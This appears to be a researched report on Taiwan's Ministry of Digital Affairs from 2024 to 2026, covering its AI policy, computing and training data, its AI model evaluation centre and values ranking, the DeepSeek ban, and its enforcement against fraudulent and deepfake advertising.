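# Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs under Huang Yen-nun and Lin Yi-jing

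## The ministry and its two ministers since 2024

The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA, 數位發展部) is Taiwan's cabinet ministry for digital policy, telecommunications resources, cybersecurity and the digital industries. It opened on 27 August 2022. According to MODA's *Ministers since 2022* (2025), Audrey Tang served as minister until 20 May 2024, Huang Yen-nun from that day until 1 September 2025, and Lin Yi-jing has led the ministry since. Huang and Lin, both computer scientists, made AI central to the ministry's plans. They had about 500 staff and a budget that fell by 29 per cent in 2025.

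### Structure and place in government

The Legislative Yuan, Taiwan's parliament, passed the law creating the ministry in December 2021. The ministry took over telecommunications work from the transport ministry and the National Communications Commission, support for digital industries from the economics ministry, and cybersecurity from a department of the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet. It has six departments and two subordinate agencies. The Administration for Digital Industries supports software and internet companies, while the Administration for Cyber Security oversees the protection of government systems. The ministry also supervises the National Institute of Cyber Security, a research body.

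The founding law caps the ministry's staff at 598, with 300 posts open to people from outside the civil service. The ministry had 547 staff at the end of 2023 and 509 at the end of 2025, according to its performance report for 2025. The report attributes part of that year's underspending to difficulty recruiting.

The minister serves in the Executive Yuan under Premier Cho Jung-tai, who has been in office since May 2024. The Legislative Yuan questions the minister and votes on the ministry's budget. Its cuts stopped two of MODA's 44 monitored projects at the start of 2025, and work resumed only after a supplementary budget passed in August. In June 2026, after reports that staff at the National Institute of Cyber Security had exploited an internal flaw to reach sensitive data, an opposition legislator proposed cutting NT$10 million from the institute's funding. MODA admitted management failings,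 according to the Central News Agency report *資安院內部駭侵案 數發部承認管理疏失6月底檢討* (2026).

MODA shares AI policy with the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), the cabinet body for science policy. The NSTC builds state supercomputers and drafted the AI Basic Act. It also runs TAIDE, a project begun in April 2023 to produce a Taiwanese large language model. MODA is responsible for opening up government data and helping companies turn AI into products.

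The division has not always worked smoothly. AmCham Taiwan's *2026 digital economy position paper* (2026), written on behalf of foreign business, called for one digital roadmap in place of "fragmented, ministry-specific mandates". Cho had already moved in that direction. In May 2026 he announced a national AI strategy committee that he would head, and the NSTC took on drafting Taiwan's first national AI guidelines, according to *#數發部 新聞*, an index of stories on the ministry from the financial news site 鉅亨網. With the premier coordinating and the NSTC drafting, MODA is one participant among several.

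### Huang Yen-nun and the three arrows

Tang had run the preparations for the ministry and then led it for almost 21 months. In that time MODA joined the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web. It also became an observer in the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments, and set up a centre for testing AI models.

Huang (also written Yennun Huang) was a research fellow at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, before becoming minister. Born in 1960, he studied electrical engineering at National Taiwan University and earned a doctorate at the University of Maryland. His field was fault tolerance, the design of systems that keep working when parts of them fail. He worked at AT&T Labs in the United States and then at Taiwan's Institute for Information Industry. He also ran a company called VeeTIME and served on the cabinet's science and technology board.

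In an interview soon after taking office, Huang put industry first. *New minister targets Taiwan's digital economy over NT$1 trillion* (Chung, 2024) reported that he saw encouraging profit as the ministry's role and wanted to lift the digital economy above NT$1 trillion (about US$31 billion) within two years. He planned AI "eco-parks" in northern and southern Taiwan, with incentives for foreign and local companies. He also thought Taiwan should combine its software and hardware and sell the package to farms, hospitals and factories.

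The order of priorities had changed by 28 May 2024, when Huang presented the "three arrows" described in MODA's *Minister Huang Unveil the three arrows for Digital Development*. Fighting fraud now came first, because scams were the public's main concern. Resilience, meaning networks that survive cyberattacks and natural disasters, came second, and the digital economy came third. Huang cut the overseas travel budget and put more money into anti-fraud systems. He compared MODA to the transport ministry, which plans roads and makes traffic rules. He said MODA would look after a digital highway but needed other ministries to complete and maintain it.

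It is hard to say whether Huang's trillion-dollar target was met, partly because he described it in more than one way. In the interview, it covered the whole digital economy. At the briefing, it covered AI, software and cybersecurity, which he expected to become trillion-dollar industries by 2026. The Executive Yuan adopted a similar goal for 2026 that September. The clearest figure is for cybersecurity. MODA put that industry's output at NT$91.24 billion in 2025 and hoped it would pass NT$100 billion in 2026. Even if it did, AI, software and anything else the target covers would have to supply the other nine-tenths, so the figure does not show that the target was met.

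Huang's departure became public on 22 August 2025, when a cabinet spokesperson confirmed to Focus Taiwan, the Central News Agency's English service, that Cho had approved it. Huang returned to Academia Sinica to head its information security centre. On 27 August the cabinet named his deputy, Lin, as his successor in a reshuffle that moved 16 senior officials, according to Focus Taiwan's *Deputy Minister Lin Yi-jing to head Ministry of Digital Affairs* (2025).

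### Lin Yi-jing and the private market

Lin (also written Lin Yi-ching) spent most of his career in business. Born in Taichung in 1965, he studied computer science at National Taiwan University and earned a doctorate at Brown University. He worked at IBM Research, at a circuit board maker and at the security company Trend Micro, where he directed product research and development. In 2002 he founded L. Labs, which used AI to teach languages, and ran it until he became deputy minister in 2024.

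Lin's four priorities in September 2025 were the AI industry, cybersecurity, fraud and digital government. The first three largely continued Huang's programme, which Lin had helped to run. He named five tools for the AI industry: computing power, data, talent, marketing and funding. Focus Taiwan's *New MODA head lays out ambitions for Taiwan AI ecosystem* (2025) reports that start-ups would get free computing power and a bank of Taiwanese training data. MODA would also publish guidelines on what counts as AI expertise and help developers find customers in health care, long-term care and manufacturing. Lin wanted them to win "large and stable orders" as soon as possible.

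The programme reflected Lin's general view, set out in MODA's *New Minister of Digital Affairs Lin Yi-jing Takes Office* (2025), that innovation, above all in software, comes from a free and competitive private market, and that the ministry's core task is to create conditions in which companies can grow. He has applied the same thinking to security. In November 2026 a legislator pointed out that a platform for sharing information on cyber threats had 2,350 members against a target of 4,000. According to 報新聞's *個資外洩頻傳 林宜敬：72小時內修補、通報、通知客戶* (2026), Lin replied that the government could not force companies to join. He is less permissive about fraud, and has said that Google, Meta and LINE "cannot be just bystanders".

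Lin appeared before the legislature as minister on 18 November 2026. Local elections in late November prompted talk of another cabinet reshuffle. *選後內閣該改組？* ("Should the cabinet be reshuffled after the election?"; 黃, 2026) reports that Cho said on 1 December there had been no in-depth discussion of changes to the cabinet.

### Budgets, start-ups and computing power

MODA gets its money from the government's annual general budget and from special budgets, which pay for separate programmes such as the multi-year infrastructure plan. Special budgets supplied more than half of the ministry's money in 2023 and 2024.

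| Budget, NT$ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 5,561 | 7,101 | 5,822 |
| Special | 8,062 | 7,805 | 4,690 |
| Total | 13,623 | 14,906 | 10,512 |

About 70 per cent of the fall in 2025 came from the special budgets. MODA also left some of the reduced sum unspent, mainly because it had changed a plan to help local governments with cybersecurity and no longer needed NT$391.5 million in subsidies. The Administration for Digital Industries asked for more than NT$6.5 billion for 2027, an increase of about NT$1.2 billion. This request exceeds the whole ministry's general budget for 2025, although some of the difference may come from moving programmes out of special budgets.

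The largest sum attached to Lin's AI plans is a NT$10 billion fund for start-ups, and very little of it has reached companies. The National Development Fund, a state investment body, approved the scheme in August 2024, while Huang was minister. The scheme allows seven years for investing and three for selling the stakes, and the state invests alongside private investors the scheme has selected. Applications opened in March 2025. MODA (2026) reported to the legislature that the scheme had approved six investments worth about NT$75.56 million by the end of February 2026. That is less than one per cent of the fund, and about a twentieth of what the scheme would have invested by then at an even pace over seven years. The investments also brought in some NT$300 million of private money, and a new fund can be expected to start slowly, but MODA forecast only eight approved cases by the end of 2026.

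The gap between the ministry's aims and its means is clearest in computing power. Since 2024 MODA has offered companies a shared pool of 40 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train and run most AI models. The pool has 32 Nvidia H100s and eight AMD MI300Xs. Under rules the Administration for Digital Industries (2026) issued in June, software, information-service and third-party payment companies registered in Taiwan can use it for free. Companies less than eight years old have priority, and those with Chinese investment may not apply.

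By MODA's count, 186 companies had used the pool by the end of 2025 and had developed 266 models or services with it. Eighty companies had turned their work into products. Those are respectable results for 40 chips, though they do not show how many of the companies would have managed with rented machines.

MODA plans to have 140 GPUs by the end of 2026, while Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, intends to build a data centre with more than 10,000 by 2027. Lin has acknowledged the gap, according to Chuang's *Taiwan turns to Stargate playbook*, and has responded by bringing in private capital.

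MODA is using a law on private participation in public infrastructure to get AI computing centres built. It proposed adding the centres to the list of major projects that qualify for tax relief, and the finance ministry announced the change on 30 March 2026. MODA then invited companies to apply by 14 May to build, own and operate centres. It required applicants to follow the cybersecurity law and to prepare off-site backups and plans for keeping services running in an emergency, and it encouraged special offers for local residents and disadvantaged groups. Central News Agency's *NDC* (2026) reported that the government had received applications by late May and expected to sign the first contract by the end of the year. MODA then gave notice of a public hearing in Kaohsiung, in the south, on 17 July.

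How much the public will get in return is less settled. At a hearing on a centre planned by a company in the Gigabyte group, a member of the public who worked in software asked what the project would do for the software industry, and whether a 25 per cent share for public benefit would be provided as computing time. The company said it would keep studying how to give computing power back. According to MODA's record of the hearing, the ministry's representative conceded that companies were ahead of the government on GPUs.

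On 31 August 2026 Huang, by then out of office, put Taiwan's stock at about 30,000 GPUs, against some 40,000 in Japan and a South Korean plan to buy 260,000 by 2030. He added that Taiwan would also need enough energy to run its GPUs. Lin responded the next day by promising more than 10,000 GPUs' worth of computing capacity within a year, Focus Taiwan reported. If all of that is additional, it would raise Huang's total by about a third. It would also be some 70 times the size of the pool MODA plans to have, so keeping the promise depends almost entirely on what private companies build and when.

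### The sovereign AI training corpus

Lin uses "sovereign AI" for AI that reflects a country's own language and perspective and runs on computers subject to its laws. In *「主權AI」合法利用著作之精進可能*, the legal scholar Chang Chung-hsin (章, 2025) applies the term more strictly, only where a country depends on no foreign power for key technology, training, algorithms, operation or data. A pool of Nvidia and AMD chips would not meet that standard. Data is the part of the problem that a Taiwanese ministry can most easily address, but MODA began badly on it.

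In October 2023 a test model from Academia Sinica caused controversy because its developers had used training data from China. The Control Yuan, the government watchdog, opened an inquiry into whether the state was supplying enough text in traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan. The NSTC told investigators it estimated that such text made up less than 0.1 per cent of the training data in OpenAI's models, compared with up to 2 per cent for the simplified script used in mainland China.

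The Control Yuan's *調查報告* (investigation report) of April 2025 found both MODA and the Executive Yuan at fault. According to the report, the TAIDE team had obtained only 58 training datasets from public bodies, negotiating with each owner separately, and two of the 58 were available in full on the government's open data platform. Of 186 agency websites, four carried a waiver of rights broad enough for a developer to copy the text without asking, and three of those four belonged to MODA and its two agencies.

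MODA replied that the platform was meant to list data for general use, not to collect material for one project. The reply had some merit. The government had designed its open data rules for transparency and public convenience, and most of what agencies released was statistics, which are of little use for training a model to write. But the law creating MODA had made it responsible for data governance, and the Control Yuan found that it had not followed up even its own efforts. After a meeting in August 2023, MODA passed about 1,692 datasets to the TAIDE team. The team used none of them, but MODA did not know this, and the NSTC had given little feedback.

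As deputy minister, Lin had represented the ministry during the inquiry. In December 2024 he told investigators that MODA was drafting a law to let officials release data free of charge without fear of liability. He admitted that the draft contained no penalties for agencies that released nothing. MODA sent the draft to the Executive Yuan in October 2025, and the cabinet was still reviewing it in April 2026.

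MODA therefore launched the corpus before the law, on 24 December 2025. More than 200 public bodies contributed policy plans, research reports, official publications and other material. MODA and the Intellectual Property Office wrote a standard licence so that developers no longer had to negotiate with each agency separately. By April 2026 the corpus held over 3,000 datasets and more than 1.1 billion tokens, the words or word fragments into which a language model divides text. The Control Yuan, which put the count at 1.2 billion tokens, closed its case on 14 April and credited its own inquiry with bringing about the corpus.

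This resolved much of the original complaint, at least for government text. The collection is still small next to the trillions of tokens that developers use to train leading models, so it is better suited to adapting an existing model than to training one from scratch. It also leans towards official prose. In July 2026 MODA added about 20 million tokens in or about Hakka, a minority language, which made up less than 2 per cent of the total.

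On 15 September 2026 MODA began collecting privately owned works for its training corpus. Lin gave two of his own books, and several writers, publishers and e-book platforms signed consent forms. The ministry relies on owners' goodwill because developers in Taiwan generally need permission to copy protected works for training, unless a court accepts the copying as fair use. Lin told the Control Yuan in 2024 that if owners insisted on payment, their work would stay out for the time being. This spares the ministry long negotiations, but the corpus may lack some of the best-edited writing in the country. ETtoday, a private news site, gave the TAIDE team articles for free, while the publicly funded Central News Agency asked to be paid.

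## Testing AI models and barring DeepSeek from government

MODA built its training corpus to help developers make models that are accurate about Taiwan. Its AI Evaluation Center (AIEC) tests how well Taiwanese and foreign models perform. The ministry also restricts which AI products officials may use, giving more weight to a model's country of origin than to its test results.

### How the AI Evaluation Center works

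Tang opened the centre on 6 December 2023. Its partners were the National Institute of Cyber Security and the Industrial Technology Research Institute, a large applied research body. Developers at the launch included the TAIDE team, Meta and Microsoft, according to Taipei Tech's *2023 Ministry of Digital Affairs launches AI product and system evaluation center* (2023).

In March 2024, the Administration for Digital Industries set out the testing method in draft guidelines, *人工智慧(AI)產品與系統評測參考指引(草案)*. A policy committee designs and promotes the testing scheme, while a technical review group checks that the test items are sound and complete. Testing laboratories take applications from developers and run the tests. A verification body then assesses the written evidence, which can come from an accredited laboratory or the developer.

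Testing is voluntary. The guidelines cover five industries that MODA oversees: information, telecommunications, broadcasting, cybersecurity and the internet. They use four levels of risk taken from the European Union's draft AI Act. MODA recommends testing for language models in high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or grading students. Companies can decide for themselves whether to test products that carry less risk, including most chatbots.

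A developer who wants a model tested connects it to the centre's software and provides its settings, such as the one that controls how random its answers are, so that the centre tests the product in the form customers will use. The tester chooses the test items, the level of risk and the field of use. The software then automatically sends the model questions, checks the answers and displays the results.

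The guidelines list ten criteria: safety, explainability, resilience, fairness, accuracy, transparency, accountability, reliability, privacy and security. The draft contains tests for five of them.

| Criterion | What the test does |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Checks whether the model uses Taiwanese vocabulary |
| Reliability | Asks the model to pick out the key words of a short text, and to cope with wrong or misplaced characters |
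| Security | Tries to make the model reveal its hidden instructions or break its rules |
| Privacy | Looks for answers containing identity card, telephone or credit card numbers |
| Fairness | Changes one detail about a person, such as age, religion or occupation, and checks whether the answer stays the same |

In 2024, Tang gave Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI an example of the accuracy test, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*. The software prompts a model to translate "please give me some potato" into the Mandarin used in Taiwan. The correct word for potato is 馬鈴薯. Using 土豆, the usual word in mainland China, counts as an error because many people in Taiwan would take it to mean peanuts. Tang said the centre would show developers a sample of the questions and withhold the rest.

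These tests are simple enough to run on many models, but they leave a lot out. The privacy test looks for numbers in a particular format, so it would miss a model that disclosed someone's illness in an ordinary sentence. The draft has no tests for safety or accountability, which are much harder to automate. Tang told the companies that some criteria would need expert review or public input.

A developer that has its model tested gets a report, which it can use to see whether a new version has improved and to reassure customers. The draft sets no pass mark, and a good result gives the developer no licence or other legal right. A company can also sell its model without testing it. Companies may present the result as more than a report. A headline on the technology site mashdigi, *APMIC ACE-1-24B passed the AIEC trustworthy test certification*, described one Taiwanese company's model as among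 the first "trustworthy" traditional Chinese models in Taiwan.

### Which models the centre has tested

By the end of 2025 companies had submitted 90 products and models, according to MODA's April 2026 report to the legislature. The centre had also tested 77 open models on its own initiative. Anyone can download and run an open model, so the centre does not need the developer's permission to test it. MODA reported in October 2025 that the centre had worked with the chip designer MediaTek, Foxconn's research institute and the chemicals company Chang Chun.

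MODA planned to bring the number of open models tested to 145 in 2026. The centre had already assessed 163 language models by 29 July, according to 中央社's *林宜敬：AIEC以台灣觀點評測模型 主權AI可創造商機* (2026). By 2 September the total was 188.

The centre has also worked with LNE, France's national testing laboratory, on measuring how well AI understands dialects and proverbs, and the two plan to publish their findings together. It plans to try an AI verification scheme from the American safety company UL Solutions. Such links could help Taiwanese developers sell abroad, where a good score on Taiwanese vocabulary is of little use. Lin sees evaluation as a possible export, along with software for managing computing power.

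### What the "Taiwan values" ranking measures

MODA's best-known ranking covers traditional Chinese, understanding of Taiwanese society, and "Taiwan values". In 2025 the centre was using questions from the national examination for junior high school students. It later moved to the university entrance examination and added questions on values. For the results published on 2 September 2026, it used about five years of entrance papers in Chinese and social studies, according to *讓你的AI懂臺灣！數位發展部公布臺灣主權AI評測結果，攜手產官打造可信任AI生態系* (邱, 2026). The values questions covered matters on which MODA believes Taiwanese society broadly agrees.

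Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took the top three places. 吳 (2026) reported in *數發部台灣主權AI評測出爐 本土模型「雅婷智慧」奪第4* that Yating, a Taiwanese model, came fourth out of 188. Wang reported in *APMIC's Traditional Chinese model ACE-1 ranks in global top 5* a claim by APMIC, another Taiwanese developer, that its ACE-1 model had come in the top five, and first on values, in an earlier round published on 6 May.

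It is less clear how Chinese models did. Meishi Journal's *台灣AIEC評測中心42款模型實測指南*, an anonymous guide, says that some scored reasonably well in a round covering 42 models. But the guide is weak evidence, because it dates the round to 2024 and lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025.

The September results are a little awkward for the ministry. When Lin presented them, he said that language models in general handled traditional Chinese poorly, had too little information about Taiwan, lacked a Taiwanese point of view, and might apply another country's laws or political narratives even when answering in traditional Chinese. Yet three American companies beat every Taiwanese developer on a test designed to detect those faults. Their models may still have the faults in everyday use, but the results give Taiwanese agencies little reason to prefer a local model.

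Fourth place is still a good result for Yating, whose resources are far smaller, although the ranking does not show how close it came to the leaders. Industry representatives at the announcement said Taiwanese companies did not need to match the largest foreign models at everything and could instead build products for fields such as law, finance, education and medicine, where local rules and practice matter. The centre plans to test such specialised models using material from the ministries responsible for each field.

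Another difficulty is that past examination papers are public, and developers train their models on text from the internet. Some models have probably seen the questions and answers, so part of their score may come from memory. Tang's plan to keep most questions secret would have reduced this problem. The advantage of examinations is that teachers wrote them to test what an educated young person in Taiwan should know, and anyone can check the answers.

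The values questions are harder to judge because someone has to decide what Taiwanese people agree on. Under Tang, MODA had used one way of finding out. In March 2024 it brought more than 400 people together online to discuss how platforms and governments should handle deceptive AI content, after texting a survey to 200,000. A similar exercise could give the values questions a firmer basis than officials' judgement. But a test limited to points of agreement will tend to avoid the subjects where a model's bias would matter most, such as Taiwan's relationship with China.

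A more basic objection is that a government scoring models on Taiwanese values could look like a milder version of China's requirement that providers of public AI services uphold "core socialist values". But MODA's test is voluntary, and a low score does not stop a company from selling its model to the public. The objection would be stronger if ministries began requiring a good score for government contracts.

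Lin has defended the tests by arguing that people increasingly learn about the world through AI. On a visit to Washington in September 2026, he quoted George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* on controlling the past and said that some authoritarian states were trying to use AI to reinterpret history. Newtalk reported that MODA passes its results to developers to help them improve their models. This may be the most practical use of the ranking, because Taiwan is a small market with few other ways to influence how American companies train their models.

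The Taiwanese AI company iKala also promotes its own benchmark, TMMLU+, which covers 66 fields of local knowledge. iKala wrote in the magazine 數位時代 that it planned to add tests for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and for models that handle images and sound. With a second benchmark, developers can check whether a high rank reflects real knowledge of Taiwan or just a good match with MODA's questions.

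A model can know Taiwanese history and support democracy when asked about it, but still be unsafe because users can trick it into breaking its rules. The ranking does not measure whether a model would help someone carry out a cyberattack, or where an online service sends its users' data. The centre's separate security and privacy tests cover some of this, but they do not count towards the ranking that MODA publicises.

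### The decision on DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with a powerful model that people could use for free online or download. On 31 January MODA, then under Huang, told government bodies not to use DeepSeek. The restriction covered central and local agencies, public schools, state-owned companies, operators of critical infrastructure and foundations set up with government money. MODA said DeepSeek was a Chinese product and that using it could send information across borders and leak it.

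For its notice, the ministry relied on principles the Executive Yuan had issued in 2019 to limit the use of products that endanger national cybersecurity, so it did not need a new rule. On 3 February Premier Cho announced a complete ban in government agencies. MODA's notice had already reached most of the public sector, so Cho's announcement mainly gave the ban the cabinet's authority.

Cho's government worried about leaks and also objected to censorship in DeepSeek's answers, a concern other parts of the state have taken up. In July 2025 the Investigation Bureau, which handles counter-intelligence, ran a cover feature on Chinese AI in its magazine 清流雙月刊. One contributor, Liu Chih-nien of the Asia-Pacific Peace Research Foundation, described large reasoning models as a new weapon in China's foreign propaganda.

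In November 2025, the National Security Bureau, Taiwan's main intelligence agency, published the results of its checks on five Chinese AI products, including DeepSeek. It reported that their apps collected too much personal data and that their answers on Taiwan followed Beijing's position. The findings supported the ban but came nine months after it.

### From cabinet rule to law

The restriction gained a basis in statute when an amended Cyber Security Management Act took effect on 1 December 2025. According to MODA's April 2026 report, Article 11 bars public agencies from downloading, installing or using products that endanger national cybersecurity. The ban also applies to devices that agencies issue to staff for work. Such products include information and communications products from mainland Chinese, Hong Kong and Macau brands, so the law covers DeepSeek without naming it. Where security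 requires, the ban extends to screens and internet access that agencies provide for the public.

The law is looser for bodies outside government proper, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Article 27 allows but does not require the ministry in charge of each sector to restrict these products. The restrictions on an electricity company therefore depend partly on the economics ministry, whereas the 2025 notice had put such companies under the same restriction as government agencies.

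MODA has also written a procedure for judging whether a product is dangerous. Agencies send in what they know, and MODA consults the other authorities concerned and shares the conclusion with the rest of government. This allows it to act against a risky product from any country, though the law already treats Chinese brands as dangerous.

The ban is easiest to justify for DeepSeek's website and app, which send what users type to the company. An agency that downloads the open model and runs it on its own computers can avoid sending data to DeepSeek. But Article 11 covers downloading and installing as well as use, so its wording appears to ban local copies too.

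The law is harder to apply to modified copies. A Taiwanese company can train an open Chinese model further and sell it under its own name. The law refers to Chinese brands, and the new product may not count as one. MODA could settle the matter by requiring suppliers to disclose which model they started from.

Checking compliance is difficult too. For 2026, MODA planned 30 on-site cybersecurity audits and a trial of 30 AI-assisted remote audits. These audits examine how well agencies follow the law in general, and 60 of them can reach only a small share of the agencies and schools under the ban. MODA also planned to audit 15 important government contractors. Private phones are a gap, because an official can use one to paste a document into DeepSeek at home. Compliance therefore depends heavily on whether staff have a useful alternative.

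### What officials may use instead

MODA's main alternative is TryAI, a platform where agencies can try AI tools before buying them. It offers more than 32 language models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and TAIDE, and over 20 ready-made tools for tasks such as drafting official documents and summarising meetings. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Government AI Trial Platform (TryAI)* says each agency works in a separate environment and can see only the data it has uploaded. MODA approves every account and keeps usage records for a year.

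More than 30 agencies have used the platform. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *MODA Launches Government AI Application Sandbox*, the health ministry cut the time needed to prepare certain meeting minutes from 30–40 hours to six. This success story is the digital ministry's own and omits how accurate the minutes were, but it suggests why officials might want such tools.

TryAI covers far fewer people than the ban. Only Taiwan's five branches of government and the ministries and other bodies directly under the Executive Yuan can apply, and each gets 100 accounts and a limited amount of free use. Local governments and schools have to find approved tools elsewhere. Agencies that want more can buy it through a joint government contract, which also helps Taiwanese software companies sell to public agencies.

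The ministry has written a reference manual to help officials decide how to use AI at work. Agencies tried out a draft during 2025 while MODA revised it in response to their comments. The ministry released the final version in early 2026. It also built an AI assistant that answers questions about the manual.

The AI Evaluation Center evaluates every model on the TryAI platform, but MODA's description gives no minimum score. The platform excludes all models from the People's Republic of China, so officials could not use a Chinese model there even if it came first in the centre's ranking.

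This approach is reasonable for online services, because testing a model's answers on a particular day cannot show what the Chinese government might later require the company to do with its users' data. That argument is weaker for a copy running on an agency's own computers. Hidden flaws and political bias remain concerns there, but the centre's questions on Taiwan are meant to detect political bias.

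## Policing fraudulent and deepfake advertising

MODA's ban on DeepSeek applies to officials and public bodies. The ministry also has powers over online advertising that apply to some of the world's largest internet companies, and it uses these powers against scams that increasingly rely on AI.

Many of these scams begin with a social media advertisement for a fake investment or online shop, often using famous names to seem believable. Taipei Times (2023) reported that scammers were using Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, and Sophie Chang, the wife of the founder of the chipmaker TSMC. A stolen photograph may be enough, but a deepfake, a synthetic or altered image, video or voice recording that passes for a real person, is more persuasive. The legal scholar 張明偉 explains that the word combines "deep learning" and "fake", and that the technique includes swapping faces and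 copying voices. The software is trained on large numbers of pictures and recordings, which are easy to find for public figures.

Fraud had been growing for years before the government gave MODA a large role in fighting it. A Control Yuan study found that prosecutors' new telecom and online fraud cases rose every year from 34,947 in 2019 to a record in 2023. The law firm Winkler Partners, in *Online Advertising Platforms' Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, put such cases at 18 to 31 per cent of all new cases at district prosecutors' offices. Advertising was a major source of fraud. An opinion article in Taipei Times (2024) cited police orders to remove 140,000 fake advertisements between January 2023 and July 2024, more than 90 per cent of them videos on Facebook and YouTube.

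The law already covered parts of the problem. From 2023, platforms had to remove suspected fraudulent investment advertisements within 24 hours of a police notice or pay NT$120,000 for each breach, but the rule did not cover other scams. Parliament had also raised the maximum penalty for fraud using computer-generated images or voices to seven years in prison, according to Shan in *Legislature passes stiffer jail, fine for deepfake fraud*. This penalty applies to the scammer, who may be abroad, and does not require anyone to remove the advertisement.

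The online citizens' assembly that MODA held in March 2024 backed labels on AI-generated content and temporary suspension of accounts that repeatedly deceive people, according to a MODA transcript.

### What the anti-fraud act requires

The Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act (詐欺犯罪危害防制條例), or anti-fraud act, took effect on 31 July 2024. The Presidential Office's *總統府公報 第7734號* (2024) published it alongside changes to the laws on communications surveillance, criminal procedure and money laundering. The act imposes duties on banks, telecom companies and several kinds of internet business. MODA supervises four of these industries: advertising platforms, third-party payment services, online shops and online games.

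Only large advertising platforms have to comply. MODA considers the risk that scammers will use a platform and whether its monthly visitors from Taiwan exceed five per cent of the population, or about 1.2 million people. These criteria draw on Britain's Online Safety Act. In September 2024 MODA designated four foreign operators and told them to name a legal representative in Taiwan by 31 October, according to Global Compliance News' *Taiwan new anti fraud regulations for online advertising platforms* (2024). The four are Google, LINE, Meta and TikTok. MODA added Meta's Threads in 2025, bringing the number of platforms to seven.

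These companies must check the identity of whoever places an advertisement and whoever pays for it. Under MODA's verification rules, an advertiser can show an original document in person or send a copy online. With an online copy, the platform must add another check, such as a digital signature, a match with a bank account, or a live video call with safeguards against masks and recorded footage. A one-time password is also allowed, but it is a weak check because it shows that someone controls a phone, not that the identity card belongs to them.

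Each advertisement must show who placed it and who paid for it. It must also carry a label if it uses a deepfake or an AI-generated image of a person. Scammers are unlikely to label their own fakes, so the labelling rule mainly informs people about honest advertisements. A missing label also gives the authorities a simple breach to cite. At a meeting with Tang in 2024, Meta's representative warned against treating the label as a test of harm, since much AI-generated content is harmless.

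Platforms must act when they discover a fraudulent advertisement or when MODA or the police notify them of one. After a notice, they have 24 hours to remove the advertisement, stop showing it or restrict who can see it. Shan (2024) reported in *Ministry unveils online fraud enforcement rules* that platforms can be fined up to NT$25 million for missing the deadline. That is about 200 times the penalty under the 2023 rule. Tang has also described a rule that makes a platform liable for victims' losses if it ignores a notice about a scam in a sponsored advertisement. For a large scam, those losses could exceed the fine.

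The platforms must also write anti-fraud plans and publish transparency reports. The detailed rules took effect on 30 November 2024. According to Taipei Times (2025), parliament amended the act in December 2025, lowering the threshold for high-value fraud from NT$5 million to NT$1 million, with offenders facing three to ten years in prison. The amendments did not change the articles on advertising disclosure and the related fines.

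### From a report to a removal

People who see a suspected scam online, such as a Facebook video in which Jensen Huang appears to recommend an investment group, can send the link to MODA's online fraud reporting and lookup platform (網路詐騙通報查詢網) through its website or app. Huang Yen-nun announced the platform in May 2024, when he made fraud the first of his three priorities. It opened for public testing that September, and the full version launched in May 2025.

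MODA then asks the person in the video, or the government agency responsible for the subject, to confirm that the advertisement is fraudulent. The ministry had tried this on a small scale with a special mailbox for public figures, which had 44 members by August 2024, according to its *數發部與Google、LINE及Meta公私協力 強化網路防詐措施* (2024). Confirmation makes mistakes less likely, but it takes time, and the platform's 24-hour period starts only when it receives the notice.

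MODA then sends the notice to Meta. Since 22 July 2025, the ministry and the platforms have accepted electronic notices as legally valid. If Meta misses the deadline, MODA can open a case, ask the company for an explanation, and decide on a fine. Police and prosecutors pursue the scammers. The Interior Ministry, which oversees the police, refers platforms' breaches to MODA, and the Executive Yuan's Anti-Fraud Command Center coordinates the agencies.

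MODA also looks for scams without waiting for a report. Since December 2023, its software has scanned advertising platforms for high-risk investment advertisements and impersonation, and it compares what it finds with reports from the public.

The companies rely more on AI. They use scams reported by the government to train their detection models and write new filtering rules, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA). A single confirmed report can therefore help block similar advertisements. MODA has also planned to use AI to sort reports and send them to the right agency, and to hold conversations that gather intelligence on scams for the police. The National Institute of Cyber Security is developing tools to detect deepfakes from a combination of sound, text and video.

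### The fines on Meta

MODA did not fine a platform until almost ten months after the act took effect, and the delay frustrated the police. In 2025 the Criminal Investigation Bureau complained that MODA had imposed no penalty even though Facebook had removed more than 38,000 scam advertisements in the first quarter. According to Taiwan News, officers described an "endless loop" in which Meta acted only after police found and reported an advertisement. Lin, then deputy minister, replied that the Interior Ministry had not sent MODA a report on the matter.

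A platform that removes an advertisement within a day of a notice has met that deadline, so 38,000 removals do not amount to 38,000 breaches, although the police had a point about who was searching for the advertisements. The argument also exposed a weakness in the division of work, because the police had much of the evidence while MODA had the power to fine.

On 22 May 2025, MODA issued the first fine, of NT$1 million, to Meta because two Facebook advertisements did not show who had placed and paid for them, according to Focus Taiwan's *MODA fines Meta NT$1 million for ad disclosure violation under anti-fraud act* (2025). Legislators asked why the ministry had acted on only two advertisements. Huang said that Meta had complied with the law in the other cases and that the police had not told MODA about the alleged fraud until 1 May, Taipei Times (2025) reported.

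MODA imposed a much larger fine on 30 June, charging Meta NT$15 million over 23 cases of missing advertiser information (Focus Taiwan, *Meta fined NT$15 million for lack of transparency about advertisers*, 2025). The ministry blamed "systemic deficiencies" in Facebook's management of advertising (TVBS News, *Taiwan fines Meta NT$15 million over Facebook ad system*, 2025).

The third decision, on 21 August, concerned slow removal. Taipei's city government had been sending Meta its notices on paper. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *MODA Accelerates Takedown of Fraudulent Content by Digitizing Workflows*, Meta said staff had to type out long web addresses by hand and confused characters such as the number 1 and the letter l. MODA still found a systemic failure. It fined the company NT$2.5 million for missing the 24-hour deadline, according to TVBS News' *Meta fined NT$2.5 million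 for ad removal delay* (2025).

In response to this episode, MODA told Meta to speed up its handling of paper notices within a month, and from 1 September let every local government report through the online platform.

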